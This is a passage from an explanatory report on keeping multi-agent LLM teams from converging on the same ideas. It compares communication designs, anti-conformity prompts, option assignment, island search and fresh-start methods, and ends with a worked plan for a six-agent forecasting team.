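|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 53.9% | 42.5% |
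| Adapted version of Learning to Share | 54.4% | 43.5% |
| Ask on Demand | 62.8% | 45.5% |

On AppWorld, the agents that could ask for help had the highest average diversity of all the teams and covered about as many resources as independent agents. On WebShop, they were slightly less diverse than independent agents but covered more products. Compared with independent agents, they used 9% more tokens on AppWorld and 8% fewer on WebShop. More communication did not help on AppWorld, where success fell to 56.7% when the software approved every request.

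This suggests that agents can help each other without becoming alike, but opening different pages is only a rough sign of thinking differently. With a smaller model, the adapted version of Learning to Share did about as well on AppWorld.

The choice of memory system matters too. Of the five that Tan and colleagues compared, MemoryOS narrowed the models' replies least.

### Prompts that resist the majority

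If agents must read the same messages, their prompts can change how they respond. Fadel and colleagues tested three strategies on the same 108 group discussions that had lost most of their variety.

- **Private Anchor.** Each agent writes one reply for itself and another for the group. The prompt for the public reply tells it to give its own view a weight of 75% to 95%, with the most weight when neighbours seem to be following each other without giving reasons.
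- **Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate.** The software removes names, merges near-identical arguments and brings back earlier arguments for a side that has almost disappeared. Each agent answers twice, with the two sides in opposite orders. Its opinion changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then by the smaller amount. Agents that stop changing their minds receive a devil's advocate argument.
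- **Role-Grounding Reasoning.** Each agent first writes a sentence about the everyday concerns of its role, then uses it in its reasoning. The prompt says that agreement alone is not a reason.

| Strategy | Mean variance in round 10 | Runs with more variance than the original | Mean round in which variance halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | | 2.8 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 0.179 | 65 of 108 | 3.9 |
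| Private Anchor, private replies | 0.169 | 68 of 108 | 2.9 |
| Order-balanced debate | 0.226 | 84 of 108 | 4.0 |
| Role grounding | 0.187 | 74 of 108 | 3.6 |

The last column leaves out runs in which the variance never halved. There were 3 of these without a strategy and between 4 and 24 with a strategy.

The strategies improved diversity itself, but usually not for long. Except in the private replies, they delayed the halving of variance by about one round. The groups had lost more variance than agents working alone, which ended at 0.324, and even order-balanced debate recovered only a little over half of that extra loss. Order-balanced debate did prevent full consensus, which 21 of the original runs had reached.

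Some of this gain may come from making agents harder to persuade. An agent that ignored every argument would also keep its opinion, and Fadel and colleagues did not measure argument quality. Role grounding made the agents sound more like their roles, with a simple classifier identifying the role from the text 74% of the time, up from 18%. But the groups in which this improved most did not reliably keep the most variance.

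Role grounding also takes the least compute, since it adds only a sentence to each reply. Order-balanced debate needs at least two replies per agent in every round, and Private Anchor needs four or five model calls. One extra round of disagreement might be worth that compute in a short discussion, but agents on a long project would need a strategy with a lasting effect.

### Assigning different options

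Agents can all read every result and still do different work if a planner, or a rule in the software, gives each one a different option to try. This arrangement had the highest chance of success in the Shared Discovery Paradox.

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a system along these lines. Several workers explore different hypotheses in separate workspaces. Each reads the others' conclusions at the start of a research cycle and publishes its own at the end, so no worker can copy another's half-finished idea. The system can also archive and clear the accumulated memory at regular intervals while keeping the best program.

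The best evidence that assignment preserves diversity comes from the specialists studied by Ning and colleagues. But assignment also makes some agents work on options that look inferior, which wastes effort if one method really is much better. Workers have to wait until the end of a cycle for results that might have helped them earlier. And a planner that runs on the same model as the workers may overlook the same ideas they would.

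### Separate groups and fresh starts

Some search systems divide agents into groups, or islands, that work separately and exchange results only occasionally. In a common version, copies of the best-performing agents periodically replace the worst, so each exchange makes the islands more alike. *PACEvolve* (2026) intervenes only when an island stops improving. It compares each island's progress since the start. If the stalled island is ahead of all the others, *PACEvolve* favors returning it to an earlier point in its own search, because no other island has better results to share.

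Splitting agents into separate groups does not always increase diversity. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that dividing a discussion into subgroups raised diversity midway and led to more sustained criticism. But with the reasoning model o1-mini, subgroups appeared to lower diversity between runs, although that comparison also mixed different personas.

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that get stuck in one line of work. Eight independent runs on the same programming task ended with scores from 68 to 100, and the gaps remained after much more computing. The researchers repeatedly asked a language model which of two programs had an approach closer to a third's, and used the answers to map the programs. Most runs stayed in one small region of the map, which the researchers call an idea basin.

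Their remedy keeps an agent's files but clears its conversation. Four agents start from nothing, and the one with the best score continues alone. After a third of the budget, the software copies that agent's files to four new agents with empty conversations. Each explores for about 6% of the budget, and the best one continues. The process repeats after two thirds of the budget. Across 13 tasks, with scores scaled from 0 to 1 and equal budgets, this method averaged 0.78. A single long run averaged 0.47, and the best of four independent runs averaged 0.54.

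Clearing the conversation and copying the agent each improved the score. On the 11 tasks used to test them separately, a single run averaged 0.45, clearing alone averaged 0.55, copying alone averaged 0.57, and doing both averaged 0.71. The gain from clearing suggests that an agent's own history can keep it stuck, as private histories seemed to do in the CORAL run that stopped improving.

The maps also show some runs moving to new approaches. On a shape-packing task, one of four fresh agents jumped 43 times as far as the typical step in a single run and found a better approach. The other three stayed where they were. A second mapping method put the jump at only about 10 times the typical step, so the distance is uncertain, but it also showed the same agent leaving and the others staying.

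This kind of diversity is temporary, because the software keeps only one of the four agents each round. Three rounds of four agents use about 72% of the budget, and three quarters of that, or 54% of the whole budget, goes to agents that the software discards. The method still did better than a single run with the same budget.

Starting fresh can't remove the prior that agents share when they run on the same model. In experiments by Ganesh and colleagues, using new random seeds or mixing models did not remove recurring flaws.

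### A plan for the forecasting team

Suppose six agents running on the same model have ten rounds to improve the electricity forecast. Each runs one experiment per round, and the team must submit a single program, which three other agents will review. The team needs common data and file formats, varied experiments at first, and agreement at the end.

| Item | Who can read it | When |
|---|---|---|
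| Data, file formats and scoring program | Everyone | From the start |
| Claims to an experiment, giving only its method and settings | The six researchers | Before it runs |
| Results, including failures and error messages | The six researchers | As soon as it finishes |
| Reasoning, rough plans and opinions about the best method | Only the author | Until the end of round 5 |
| Each reviewer's verdict | Only that reviewer | Until all three have answered |

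Sharing failures is worthwhile because agents without a log can keep making the same mistake, as Ning and colleagues found. The log should show the best result for each method instead of one overall ranking, so that early success with trees does not hide the results of other methods.

For the first five rounds, the software assigns two agents each to trees, neural networks and regression, so four of the six experiments in each round go to methods that may not be in the final program. In round 6, it moves four agents to the leading method and leaves one on each of the others. One of the four starts with the team's files and log but no conversation history. In the last two rounds, all six work on the leading method.

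The first measure to watch is the inverse Simpson index of the methods the agents actually used in each round. It should be 3 in the first five rounds and 2 in rounds 6 to 8. If five agents use trees and one uses a network in round 3, the index is 1.4, which means agents are ignoring their assignments. The software could then reject programs that use the wrong method.

The second measure is the share of experiments that repeat a method and settings already in the log, not counting deliberate repeats. If two of the six experiments in a round are repeats, the agents are not checking or respecting claims, and the software should block any experiment that another agent has claimed. If neither measure shows a problem but the score has stopped improving, the team probably needs methods that are not on its list. A new agent could propose some before reading the log.
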